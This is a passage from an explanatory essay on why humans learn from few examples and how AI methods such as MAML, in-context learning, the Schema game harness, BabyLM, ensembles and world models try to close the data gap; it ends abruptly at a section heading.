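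The prior was also not enough by itself, because good hypotheses help little if the player never reaches the evidence that would decide between them. When the researchers replaced EMPA's deliberate exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planning, it failed on many of the games.

### Evolution or childhood?

People's priors could come from evolution, childhood experience or both. The main argument against evolution as the source is that the genome is too small. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so holds two bits, which makes 6 billion bits in total, or roughly 750 megabytes. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 17,000 times that much space, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. So people can't inherit anything like the weights of a trained network.

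Evolution might have encoded compact rules for wiring up a brain in the genome, much as a few rules about objects and contact are enough to define EMPA's 10^37 games. The genome might also hold learning goals. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Adam Marblestone suggested that evolution built many loss functions, the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce, for different parts of the brain and stages of development. Together these would work as a curriculum. A language model, by contrast, spends most of its training on one simple goal, predicting the next token.

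Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, proposes that the genome's small size may help people learn from few examples, because it forces evolution to keep only what is generally useful. He and three colleagues wrote an algorithm that compresses neural networks in a similar way, but the laboratory admits that the idea is hard to demonstrate. Midler and Vazquez (2026) provide more direct support in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They simulated evolution in neural networks and found that it made later learning faster, though the journal's editors called the study useful but its evidence incomplete. These results make an evolved prior plausible but don't show how much of human learning it explains.

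Some of what people know must come from experience, because evolution can't have given anyone knowledge of arrow keys, and probably not of ladders. Dubey and colleagues point out that the priors that mattered most in their game also appear earliest in life. Babies have some notion of objects at two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they don't recognise particular objects quickly and reliably until around eighteen months to two years. This order fits the idea that evolution supplies a few general assumptions and children learn the details, but it isn't proof, because a baby can learn a good deal in two months.

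### Are priors enough?

People who think that priors explain most of the gap say that the usual comparisons are unfair, because a teenager learning to drive already knows about roads, objects and other people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees but thinks that people would win a fair comparison too. He argues that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of eighteen years of varied experience, in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by thirty hours of driving practice. If one could, he reasons, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

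One reply is that the resulting network would be too big for a car. A recent Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, and the brain has some 3,000 times as many connections. Byrnes doesn't accept that size or cost is the obstacle. Nobody has run the experiment, so the absence of such a car is only indirect evidence that existing methods need more than richer early experience. Some of Byrnes's opponents agree that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, and they disagree with him mostly about how different those ideas will be from current methods.

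Patel makes a related objection in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on training data. If the trillions of tokens in a model's training only made up for what evolution gives people, a trained model should learn each further skill from as little material as an educated adult needs, yet developers still need large amounts of expert material for each one. This is a good argument about training that changes the weights, but it is less convincing about learning from the current input, where the best models now need fewer actions than people to master an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game.

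Another possible explanation is the brain's *size*, since larger networks learn more from the same data. Byrnes considers it coherent to think of the brain as an enormous language model but rejects the idea, partly because the brain keeps learning throughout life and its wiring looks nothing like a language model's. According to the scaling formula, size explains only a small part of the gap, but the formula describes networks trained with today's methods and may not apply to brains.

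*Planning and replay* let a learner get more out of each experience. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* points out that a good Frostbite player could use what she already knows about the game to plan for a new goal, with little or no extra practice. It also suggests that people may learn by replaying experiences while they dream or rest. Byrnes doubts that replay explains much of the gap. DeepMind's AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and Byrnes would count all of them even if most had taken place "in its head". At one minute a game, a person would need 76 years without sleep to imagine that many. Replay in the brain might be faster and unconscious, but Byrnes finds this implausible. People also take in little new experience while they are replaying old ones.

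Finally, people *choose much of their own experience*. Suppose the program in the number game accepts every number up to some limit. A player who always asks about the middle of the remaining range finds the limit in at most seven questions. If someone else picks the questions at random, the player may need about 150 on average to be sure, because both the limit and the number just above it have to come up. EMPA's failures with random exploration show the same effect in a more complex setting. But the player has to know there is a limit to find in order to choose good questions, so this advantage adds to the benefit of a prior and can't replace it.

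### What each explanation predicts for machines

If evolved priors are the main cause, a machine with the right starting assumptions or learning goals should learn quickly without a vast training set. Those assumptions should also be compact, because in people they had to fit in a genome. Developers would not have to build them in as explicit rules, the way EMPA does. Lake and colleagues put Tenenbaum's prior into an ordinary neural network by training it on 100,000 artificial examples, and its predictions then correlated at 0.997 with those of the Bayesian model. The hard part would be finding the right prior for the real world, which is much less tidy than a game with numbers.

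If people learn from few examples mainly because of their childhood experience, most of a model's training has to happen only once, and each new skill should take less training as models gain broader experience. This prediction fits the ARC-AGI-3 scores better than it fits the amount of expert material that companies still buy. On this view, a model might also need both more experience and different kinds of experience, such as watching and handling objects.

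If people learn from few examples because the brain has a better learning algorithm, current networks would stay inefficient even with the same experience as a child, until somebody finds that algorithm or an equivalent. Progress might then come in a jump. If the main cause is the brain's size, the gap should shrink steadily as networks grow, and small networks, such as those in cars, should still need a lot of data.

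Planning and replay would save data but require more computation, and should help most where real experience is slow or expensive to collect. If choosing experience matters, a model that selects its own training examples should learn more from each one than a model that receives them in random order. These effects can combine, as they do in EMPA, so success with one method would not rule out the others. The most informative test would be to give a machine only the experience one child has and measure how much it learns. If the machine failed, the remaining possible causes would be evolution, the algorithm and size, which developers could then change one at a time.

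## How do AI models learn from a handful of examples?

A machine needs a prior to learn from a handful of examples, just as a person does. In 2015 the most successful method used a prior largely designed by hand. Since then, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks on thousands of small learning problems so that the networks acquire a prior themselves. The older methods matter less for engineering today, but their priors are easier to inspect than a language model's.

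### Characters as pen movements

Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum studied the handwriting problem in *Human-Level Concept Learning through Probabilistic Program Induction* (2015). They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Their method, *Bayesian program learning*, treats a character as a small program for moving a pen. To generate a new character, it selects a number of strokes, builds each stroke from a library of short pen movements, and sets how the strokes join. To write the character, it runs the program with slight variations, like those in human handwriting. Each possible choice has a probability. The researchers designed this scheme, but the system learned the library and the probabilities from drawings in 30 of the alphabets.

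To learn a new character from one image, the system works backwards to find sets of strokes that could have produced it. It scores each set by Bayes' rule, multiplying how plausible the strokes are by how well they explain the ink. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, it checks how well the same strokes, with small adjustments, would reproduce that image.

In the main test, people and machines saw one example of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to pick the one that matched a new image. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, Bayesian program learning 3.3%, and the best neural network in the comparison 8%. Bayesian program learning could also draw characters, and judges who tried to tell its drawings from a person's were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all its knowledge was about drawing with a pen, so someone would have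 to design a new scheme for faces or tools.

### The nearest average

Perhaps a learner doesn't need to reconstruct how a character came about. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* discusses a simpler possibility, that the brain already has features that separate most things from each other, so a new category takes only a quick adjustment. (In one comparison it describes, though, people learned new objects from fewer than ten examples faster than the strongest image networks did.)

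Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel's *prototypical networks* (2017) work this way. A neural network turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point in space. The system averages the embeddings of the examples in each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average.

Suppose the embeddings have two numbers each. The two examples of one character are at (1.0, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.2), so their average is (0.9, 0.1). The examples of another character average (0.1, 0.9). A new image lands at (0.7, 0.4). Its squared distance from the first average is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, and from the second 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61. The system converts these distances d₁ and d₂ into a probability:

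P(first class) = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂)) = e^(−0.13) / (e^(−0.13) + e^(−0.61)) ≈ 0.62

The network learns its embedding in *episodes*. Each episode contains a few classes, a few examples of each and more images to classify, and training adjusts the weights to make the right classes more probable. The classes keep changing, so memorising them doesn't help. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the system learns a new class by computing one average.

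If the embedding maps two characters to the same point, more examples won't separate them. In a 2019 review of progress on Omniglot, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reported that a prototypical network made about four times as many errors as Bayesian program learning on the original test.

### A better starting point

Another approach is to start from weights that adapt quickly, then change them for each new task, as in ordinary training. In 2017, Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published *model-agnostic meta-learning* (MAML), a method for finding such weights. Meta-learning means training a system on many learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones.

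MAML has two loops. The inner loop copies the starting weights θ and trains the copy on a few examples of one task:

θ′ = θ − α · ∇L_train(θ)

L_train is the error on those examples, ∇ measures how the error changes with each weight, and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop tests the adjusted copy θ′ on other examples of the same task. It then changes the original weights in the direction that would have made the adjusted copy do better:

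θ ← θ − β · ∇L_test(θ′)

Here ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the original θ, and β is another step size. The procedure then discards the copy and repeats both loops with other tasks.

An example with a single weight *w* shows how this differs from training on all the tasks together. Suppose the error on task A is 5*w*², which is lowest at 0, and the error on task B is (*w* − 10)², which is lowest at 10. Joint training settles at about 1.7, where the total error is lowest. From there, one inner step with α = 0.1 solves task A but moves *w* only to 3.3 on task B. MAML would start at 10, where task B is already solved and the error on task A is so steep that one step takes *w* to 0. So a good starting point can have a large error on a task, as long as the task is quick to learn from there.

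*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) compares such starting weights to a Bayesian prior. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used MAML to give a network a prior they had chosen. Their tasks were *formal languages*, sets of strings that follow an abstract rule, such as the set AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They wrote a Bayesian model that favours languages with short descriptions, drew many languages from it, and ran MAML with each language as one task.

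They then tested the network on 56 languages it had not seen, with between 1 and 10,000 example strings each. It needed almost as few examples as a purely Bayesian learner, while an identical network without the special starting weights needed about ten times as many. The network took at most two and a half minutes per language, whereas the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days. This speed made it practical to train the network on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, which would have been too much data for the Bayesian learner. On this material the network handled recursion, the nesting of phrases inside phrases, better than a standard network.

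It is less clear what the special training put into the network. *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) argues that such training gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simplicity. A network that can count will quickly learn a rule like "as many Bs as As", whether or not it prefers simple rules. If so, the faster learning might not extend to simple rules that need a different mechanism.

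### Learning from the current input

People who use language models rarely change the weights. They put a few examples in the prompt and rely on in-context learning. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, treat this as a skill that a network gets by practising it. Each training episode consists of some demonstrations, a query and the right answer. The network reads the demonstrations and the query together, and training adjusts its weights θ to increase

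p_θ(answer | demonstrations, query)

The demonstrations mean something different in every episode, so the network can't just store the answers. Its weights have to encode a procedure for working out an answer from the demonstrations in the input. After training, this procedure works on new demonstrations without changing the weights, so the network doesn't retain what it worked out once the input is gone. Irie and Lake think that neural networks were long poor at few-shot learning because ordinary training gave them no incentive to do it and no opportunities to practise.

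A lot of a language model's training text works like an episode, even though developers don't arrange most of it that way. Training on a list of exercises with answers, or on a story that introduces a character and keeps referring to her, rewards a model for using earlier text to predict what comes next.

With enough training, a network can learn to imitate Bayesian inference without anyone programming in Bayes' rule. Suppose each training episode shows flips of one coin. Half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. After a single head, there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads, so the chance of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Over many episodes, answering 82% after one head gives the lowest average error, so training pushes the network towards the Bayesian answer. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* points to a formal connection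 between Bayesian inference and networks that learn by trial and error, where training on many tasks supplies a prior over tasks.

### Combining new words

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't explain an ability they called *systematicity*. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", but nothing about a neural network guarantees this. Lake and Baroni replied in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a standard network can become systematic through practice.

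Lake and Baroni taught 25 people an invented language about coloured circles. "Dax" meant a red circle, and "fep" meant showing the previous circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. Another word reversed the order of the phrases on either side of it. After 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, the participants translated ten new phrases and got 80.7% exactly right. Lake and Baroni also trained a small network on 100,000 episodes, each with a different made-up language, and gave it the same test with its weights fixed. It got 82.4% right.

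It means little that these two figures are close, because the researchers trained the network to give human-like wrong answers about as often as people do. When the best version gave its most probable answer each time, it made no mistakes. A more impressive result came from an existing test in which a network is shown the command "jump" once and then has to carry out instructions such as "jump around right twice". Practice on episodes reduced the error rate from 99% to 0.2%. But the network got every answer wrong when the test required longer outputs than those in training, or used certain new sentence structures.

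Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found failures much closer to the training data. The network had practised only rules that produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a word that meant repeating a circle five times, but not a word for nine times or even for once. New networks trained without any rules that produced four circles could not reliably learn "four times", although they had practised rules that produced fewer circles and rules that produced more.

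Goodale and Mascarenhas also tried the original network on 100 random phrases that used its usual rules. It was always right on 51 and always wrong on 25. For one phrase, its accuracy was 62% when the new word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. They expect people would do better, but they didn't test any.

The network therefore learned something narrower than a general ability to combine parts. But it had only 1.4 million weights and was trained on a single kind of puzzle, so its failures are better evidence of the importance of varied training than of what current language models can do.

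### How quick learning affects the weights

Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* describes experiments by Jake Russin and his colleagues on how in-context learning interacts with slower learning in the weights. In one, a network learned about colours and animals and then had to recognise a combination it had never seen, such as a green giraffe. It could do this after practising on 12,000 similar tasks. Ellie Pavlick, who worked on the study, compares this to board games, where the first takes a while to learn but someone who has learned a hundred can pick up another quickly.

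The order of the examples also mattered. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2024) describes an earlier version of the team's work. In it, networks combined familiar parts better when related examples came in blocks. Mixing the examples prevented catastrophic forgetting but made the networks much worse at new combinations. People also do better with blocks when a task follows a simple rule.

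The researchers also found that a network was more likely to retain a task that was hard for it. If a network can already work out the answer from its input, training has little error to correct, so the weights hardly change and the network retains little. Michael Frank, another member of the team, thinks errors similarly prompt the human brain to update long-term memory. This suggests that fine-tuning a model on examples it already solves from context may have less lasting effect than developers expect.

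### From examples to exploration

In all these experiments, someone other than the model chose the examples. A player of an ARC-AGI-3 game has to produce its own evidence by trying things and remember the results over hundreds of moves, which makes the harness important.

The two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games both help it remember. One keeps its reasoning (*retained reasoning*), and the other summarises a long history (*compaction*). The ARC Prize Foundation's harness instead dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model also lost its early observations. OpenAI reports that the model wrote a sixth as many tokens with both settings on. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers such settings fair if all customers can use them and they weren't developed for the test.

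A model can also choose what to write down. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand closer to algebra than to prose, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When a different harness let the model run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

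*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness built around this way of working, which produced the near-perfect score on the public games in July. The model writes its current theory of the game as a program that takes the present screen and a move and predicts the next screen. The harness replays every move made so far and reports each wrong prediction, and the model revises the program. Next, the model searches for a good sequence of moves inside the program, which uses no moves in the real game. The sequence may aim to win the level or to test something the model doesn't yet understand. Finally, the harness makes the moves one at a time and stops as soon as the result differs from the program's prediction. For example, if the program predicts that a key will stay orange and it turns blue, the model is shown the change and has to explain it.

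With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Anthropic's coding tool, which also lets it keep notes and run code. Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of Schema mattered by removing them one at a time and having a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, play ten of the hardest games.

| Version of Schema | Score |
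|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Theory in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of earlier moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No check after each move | 52.4% |

The check after each move made the largest difference. Without it, the model once assumed that it could refuel repeatedly at the same station. This turned out to be false, but the model kept following its plan for 42 more moves and ran out of energy.

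A program can also preserve a rule for a long time. In MazeBench, a large three-dimensional world of puzzles, a model using Schema worked out the rule for sliding on ice after about 2,600 actions. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had summarised the conversation at least 20 times, the model used the same rule to plan a 38-move route through another ice maze, and every prediction was correct.

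Stronger models may not need to write such a program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, gave the same coding agent different instructions for keeping track of a game. The agent could run code under all of them. With GPT-5.5, agents that described the game in text did better than agents that also had to maintain a program in any form. Agents that had to check a program against every earlier observation did best in the main study, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, agents told only to describe the game in text finished every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. *Tycho* (2026) similarly found that programs help only some of the time, because direct reasoning is already strong.

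In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the same model with the same setting and coding tool finished only 15 of the 25 games without Schema. Some of Schema's advantage may therefore come from instructions and procedures that a text-based agent could also use. All these results are for the public games, which GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on.

Schema also helped on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra solved 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it, and lost 34 lives instead of 96. Schema helped less at maximum effort, where the model solved all 21 games with it and 19 without.

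### Tasks unlike the training tasks

A learner that gets its prior from practice can fail when the right answer lies outside that practice. Suppose the perfect Bayesian learner from the coin example sees a fair coin land heads 52 times in 100 flips. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by nine, and each tail divides them by nine, so four more heads than tails give odds of 9⁴, or about 6,600 to 1. The learner confidently predicts a 90% chance of heads. Because it has never practised on a fair coin, it gives fair coins zero probability, and no number of flips will correct it.

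Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their own method has this limit. They write that the examples within an episode can be new, but the episode as a whole has to resemble those in training. A language model's training is so varied that a task is less likely to fall outside it. Testing hypotheses, as Schema does, also helps because a failed prediction shows that the current theory is wrong, though the model still has to think of a better one.

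Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove that some errors would remain even with unlimited training. One kind arises because a prompt carries a limited amount of information. Suppose a patient's pain level is between 0 and 1, but the model sees only a rating from 1 to 10. All levels between 0.3 and 0.4 produce the same rating, so the model's best guess is the middle of that range. The average squared error is then 0.1²/12, so the guess is typically off by about 0.03. More training can't reduce this error, because the rating doesn't give the exact pain level.

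The other kind of error comes from restrictions on a model's output. If a safety rule stops a medical model from giving more than a 50% chance that a case is urgent, the model can't give the right answer for a patient whose true chance is 80%, even if it has computed that chance correctly.

These proofs rule out a model that solves every possible task from a prompt, but they put no particular limit on everyday few-shot learning. In the pain example, the unavoidable error is small, and a doctor who saw only the rating would face it too. Mguni and colleagues suggest that images and external memory could supply some of the missing information. Asking the patient a second question could also supply some.

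## Can AI models be trained on much less data?

A model can master a new game in a few hundred moves only because it has already been trained on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. Laboratories seldom tried to reduce that amount, because using less text would have saved them little money. The cost of training depends on how many tokens a network processes, and rereading a page takes as much computation as reading a new one. While good new text was available, training on it usually taught a model more than repeating old text at the same cost.

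*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training quadruples each year. (Pre-training is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns to predict text.) At those rates, computation would grow 64-fold in three years, while the amount of text would grow by only 9%.

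### A childhood's worth of words

Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, which is perhaps as many as a twelve-year-old has heard. A smaller track allows 10 million. The organisers offer a standard collection of speech to children, conversations, children's stories, film subtitles and articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. In 2025 they also limited models to about ten passes over the text. More passes had improved the previous year's entries, but the organisers thought it implausible that a child hears the same words dozens or hundreds of times.

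A popular idea is to train on a *curriculum*, such as easy text before hard text. One curriculum significantly improved results in the first round of the BabyLM Challenge, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), but the winners have mostly changed the network's design or what it has to predict. A *masked* model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next word. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learned to do both. A 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track hid the words that were hardest for the model to predict.

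Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report modest progress. In the smaller track, that winner scored 58.3 on the language tasks, one point more than the best version of GPT-BERT. In the 100-million-word track no entry beat GPT-BERT, which scored 63.0 against 58.4 for the winner. (The 2026 round, which Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, keeps both budgets and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.)

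The small models are much better at grammar than at understanding. One test measures how often a model picks the grammatical sentence from a pair such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". Some 2025 entries did about as well on it as Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama model, which was trained on trillions of tokens. On tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, every entry did worse than both Llama and people.

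Training on so little text also limits few-shot learning. The organisers had hoped to test the models with prompts alone, but found that the models didn't develop robust in-context learning. They cite earlier research in which the necessary mechanisms appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is at least twelve times what a person takes in by the age of eighteen, by Patel's count. A model trained on as many words as a child takes in can therefore learn a good deal of grammar, but can't yet learn new tasks from examples in its input.

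### Reading the same text many times

Outside BabyLM, developers can train on the same text as many times as they like. Each pass over the text is an *epoch*, and a rule of thumb from 2023 is that four epochs are nearly as good as one epoch on four times as much text. With many more epochs, a network starts to *overfit*, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

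Kim and colleagues asked how much a network could learn from 200 million tokens if computation were free. (That happens to be Patel's estimate for a person's first eighteen years.) With the usual settings, networks overfitted when they read the text too often or had too many weights, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The remedy was much stronger *weight decay*, an old technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training:

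w ← w − α · (∇L(w) + λ · w)

As in MAML's inner loop, α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the error. The extra term, λ · w, pulls the weight w towards zero, and a larger λ pulls harder. A weight stays large only if the training examples keep pushing it away from zero, which makes it harder for the network to memorise one odd sentence. Developers usually set λ to 0.1, but 3.2 worked best for the larger networks. With strong weight decay, results kept improving as networks got bigger. Kim and colleagues estimate that an infinitely large network trained this way would do as well as the standard recipe with 2.29 times as much text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, where setting λ to 1.0 cut the overfitting term in their formula by about 70%.

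The next step was an *ensemble*, a group of networks that start from different random weights and average their predictions. This may help because each network picks up different clues in the same text. Three networks with 300 million weights each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Five networks with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as the standard recipe given 3.75 times as much text. The estimate for unlimited networks of unlimited size is 5.17 times, but 3.75 is the firmer number because Kim and colleagues trained those five networks. An ensemble takes a lot of computation to run, so they also trained one small network on text written by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit.

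Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *q0*, using 100 million tokens. Instead of training each network from scratch, they save a copy of a network once it has settled, make large changes to its weights, and train it until it settles on a different set. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before. With 960 epochs in total, the ensemble did as well as a standard recipe with 12.9 times as much text. With 256 epochs the figure was already 12, so nearly four times as much computation raised it by less than a tenth.

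These experiments used tiny amounts of text by commercial standards, and it is not clear that the savings would survive in a leading model. Kim and colleagues found similar savings for collections of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves predict that these will persist. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, are less optimistic about repetition. They extend the Chinchilla formula by counting each repeated token as a fraction η of a fresh one:

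L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + η · D′)^b

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated ones. The fraction η falls as the repetitions add up, so even endless repetition is worth only a limited amount of fresh text. Relative to the size of the collection, this limit shrinks as the collection grows. The fitted constants imply that repeating 100 million tokens forever would be like adding about 30 times as much fresh text, compared with four times as much for 12 billion tokens and only a fifth as much for 20 trillion. The last figure is a huge extrapolation, since the largest collection tested had 30 billion tokens, but the trend suggests that companies with a lot of text have proportionally less to gain from repeating it.

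Both results could be right. The standard recipe in Kim and colleagues' comparison already repeats its training text, and more than half of their data saving comes from ensembles, which Qin and colleagues didn't test.

Repetition and ensembles look more promising for teaching a specialised skill to a model that already has general training. Kim and colleagues further trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Some of this gain came from the ensemble's better training settings.

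### New text from old

A developer can use documents to write new ones instead of repeating them. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first searches the training text for pairs of related documents. It then trains a network to write the second document of each pair when given the first, and runs this network on documents from the whole collection. Given a travel guide to Lisbon, for example, the network might write a review of a café there. Finally, a new model trains on the original and synthetic documents together. The synthetic documents make explicit some of the connections between documents that ordinary training uses poorly.

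Yang and colleagues tested this with runs of up to a trillion tokens, much closer to commercial scale than the ensemble experiments. The method worked consistently better than repeating the text. According to a LessWrong essay that Byrnes disputed, it achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much unique text would bring. If accuracy rises by the same amount each time the text doubles, that is equivalent to having about six times as much text (20^0.6), not twelve. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to find the pairs, train the extra network and write the documents.

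In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) tried a first stage of training without any language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes in steps, with a single rule that determines each cell's next state from the current states of the cells around it. They generated thousands of these grids, each with its own random rule, and trained a language model to predict how they would develop. The model had to work out each rule from the earlier steps, which gave it practice at in-context learning.

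Lee and colleagues trained the model on 164 million tokens of such patterns, then on ordinary text. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of words its prediction of the next word is spread across, was up to 6% lower than that of a model trained only on text. It also reached the text-only model's final perplexity with up to 1.6 times less training.

Later experiments cast doubt on this. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the tests and at first found a similar improvement, 5.4%. But changing the scale of some of the network's random starting values alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the advantage of the cellular automata disappeared. When the total computation was fixed, training partly on automata never led to better predictions of text than training only on language, even when language-only training meant repeating the same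 100 million tokens.

Catastrophic forgetting may be part of the reason, since the model started to lose its ability to predict the patterns as soon as training on text began. Mixing the patterns into the text throughout training prevented this, but didn't make the model significantly better at language. Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when automata training was added to only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. The method may therefore be useful for BabyLM, but there is little reason to expect it to help a commercial model.

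### Practising inside a prediction

Computation can also replace experience of the physical world or of a game. Reinforcement learning needs many trials, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous. *Model-based* reinforcement learning moves most of them into a simulation that the program has learned for itself, called a *world model*. It works like this:

1. The program acts in the real environment, or receives recordings of someone else acting, and stores the situations, actions and rewards.
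2. It trains a network to predict the next situation and reward from the current situation and an action.
3. Starting from a stored situation, it tries out sequences of actions inside this network.
4. It adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to favour those that led to high predicted rewards. It can then collect more real experience and repeat the process.

The main risk is that small errors build up. If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right, a sequence of 50 has about a 60% chance of having no mistakes. The policy may then learn to exploit something that works only in the simulation.

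EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, uses a world model to reduce the amount of real play it needs. Before each move, it tries a few possible actions in the model and examines the promising ones further. It also reanalyses old experience with its latest policy, so it can learn more from the same recording. After about two hours of play per Atari game, its average score was 2.43, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. A few very high scores raised that average, and the median was 1.29. The system still struggled with games that give rewards only after long exploration, where people can rely on prior knowledge.

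In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes thousands of decisions in a row, without playing the game during training. It built a world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' keystrokes and mouse movements, and then practised entirely inside that model. It did much better than earlier programs that had learned from a hundred times as much recorded play. When only 100 of those hours included the keystrokes and mouse movements, Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. A future system might therefore learn mainly from ordinary video, which is plentiful. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, so Dreamer 4 was efficient compared with other programs but not with people.

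Self-driving companies now use world models on a larger scale. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles in a world model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and Tesla trains its software in one built from its customers' videos. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million real miles by themselves, and Tesla's have driven 10 billion under supervision. World models alone have evidently not produced a car that learns to drive as quickly as a teenager, though this may be partly because the computers in cars are small.

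Companies that train language models have had less reason to use world models, because much of their reinforcement learning uses mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check real answers. The programs that language models write in the Schema harness are world models of a kind, but planning inside them doesn't change the language model's weights.

### What the savings cost

The savings from different methods can't be multiplied together. Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold estimate assumes networks of unlimited size, so it already includes much of the saving that the Chinchilla formula predicts for bigger models. It also overlaps with q0's 12.9-fold saving, which relies on ensembles and repetition too.

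If the 12.9-fold saving held for a leading model, it would reduce a 100,000-fold gap in text to nearly 8,000-fold. Whether it would hold is very uncertain, because such a model trains on at least 200,000 times as much text as q0 did. If synthetic documents saved another factor of six, the gap would still be about 1,300-fold. The gap would fall to single figures only under the most generous estimate of human sensory experience, which puts the original gap at a hundredfold.

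Computation is the other limit. Over its 960 epochs, q0 processed 96 billion tokens to match a recipe that would need 1.3 billion different tokens. If that recipe read each token once, q0 processed about 74 times as many. Its predictions also take more computation, because many networks contribute to each one. The extra computation may be worthwhile for a language with few written records, where more text isn't available, but hundreds of epochs would take too much computation for a company with trillions of tokens.

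The essay that Byrnes disputed concludes that further savings in data will increasingly require more computation. Byrnes expects somebody to discover a learning algorithm that saves both data and computation, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could then train a human-level AI from scratch. The essay's example of a method that saves both was training on cellular automata, but results from Stern and colleagues have since undermined that example. Strong weight decay is a better one because it adds almost no computation to a training step, but it reduces the data needed by a factor of only about two and works best in networks that are very large for the amount of text they are trained on.

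## Does learning from fewer examples make a system more robust and reliable?

People learn from few examples and also cope well with unfamiliar conditions, but learning theory only partly supports the expectation that a machine with the first ability will gain the second. A prior that rules out most hypotheses reduces the number of examples a learner needs, but how well the learner copes with new conditions depends on which hypotheses are left.

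### What a few examples can guarantee

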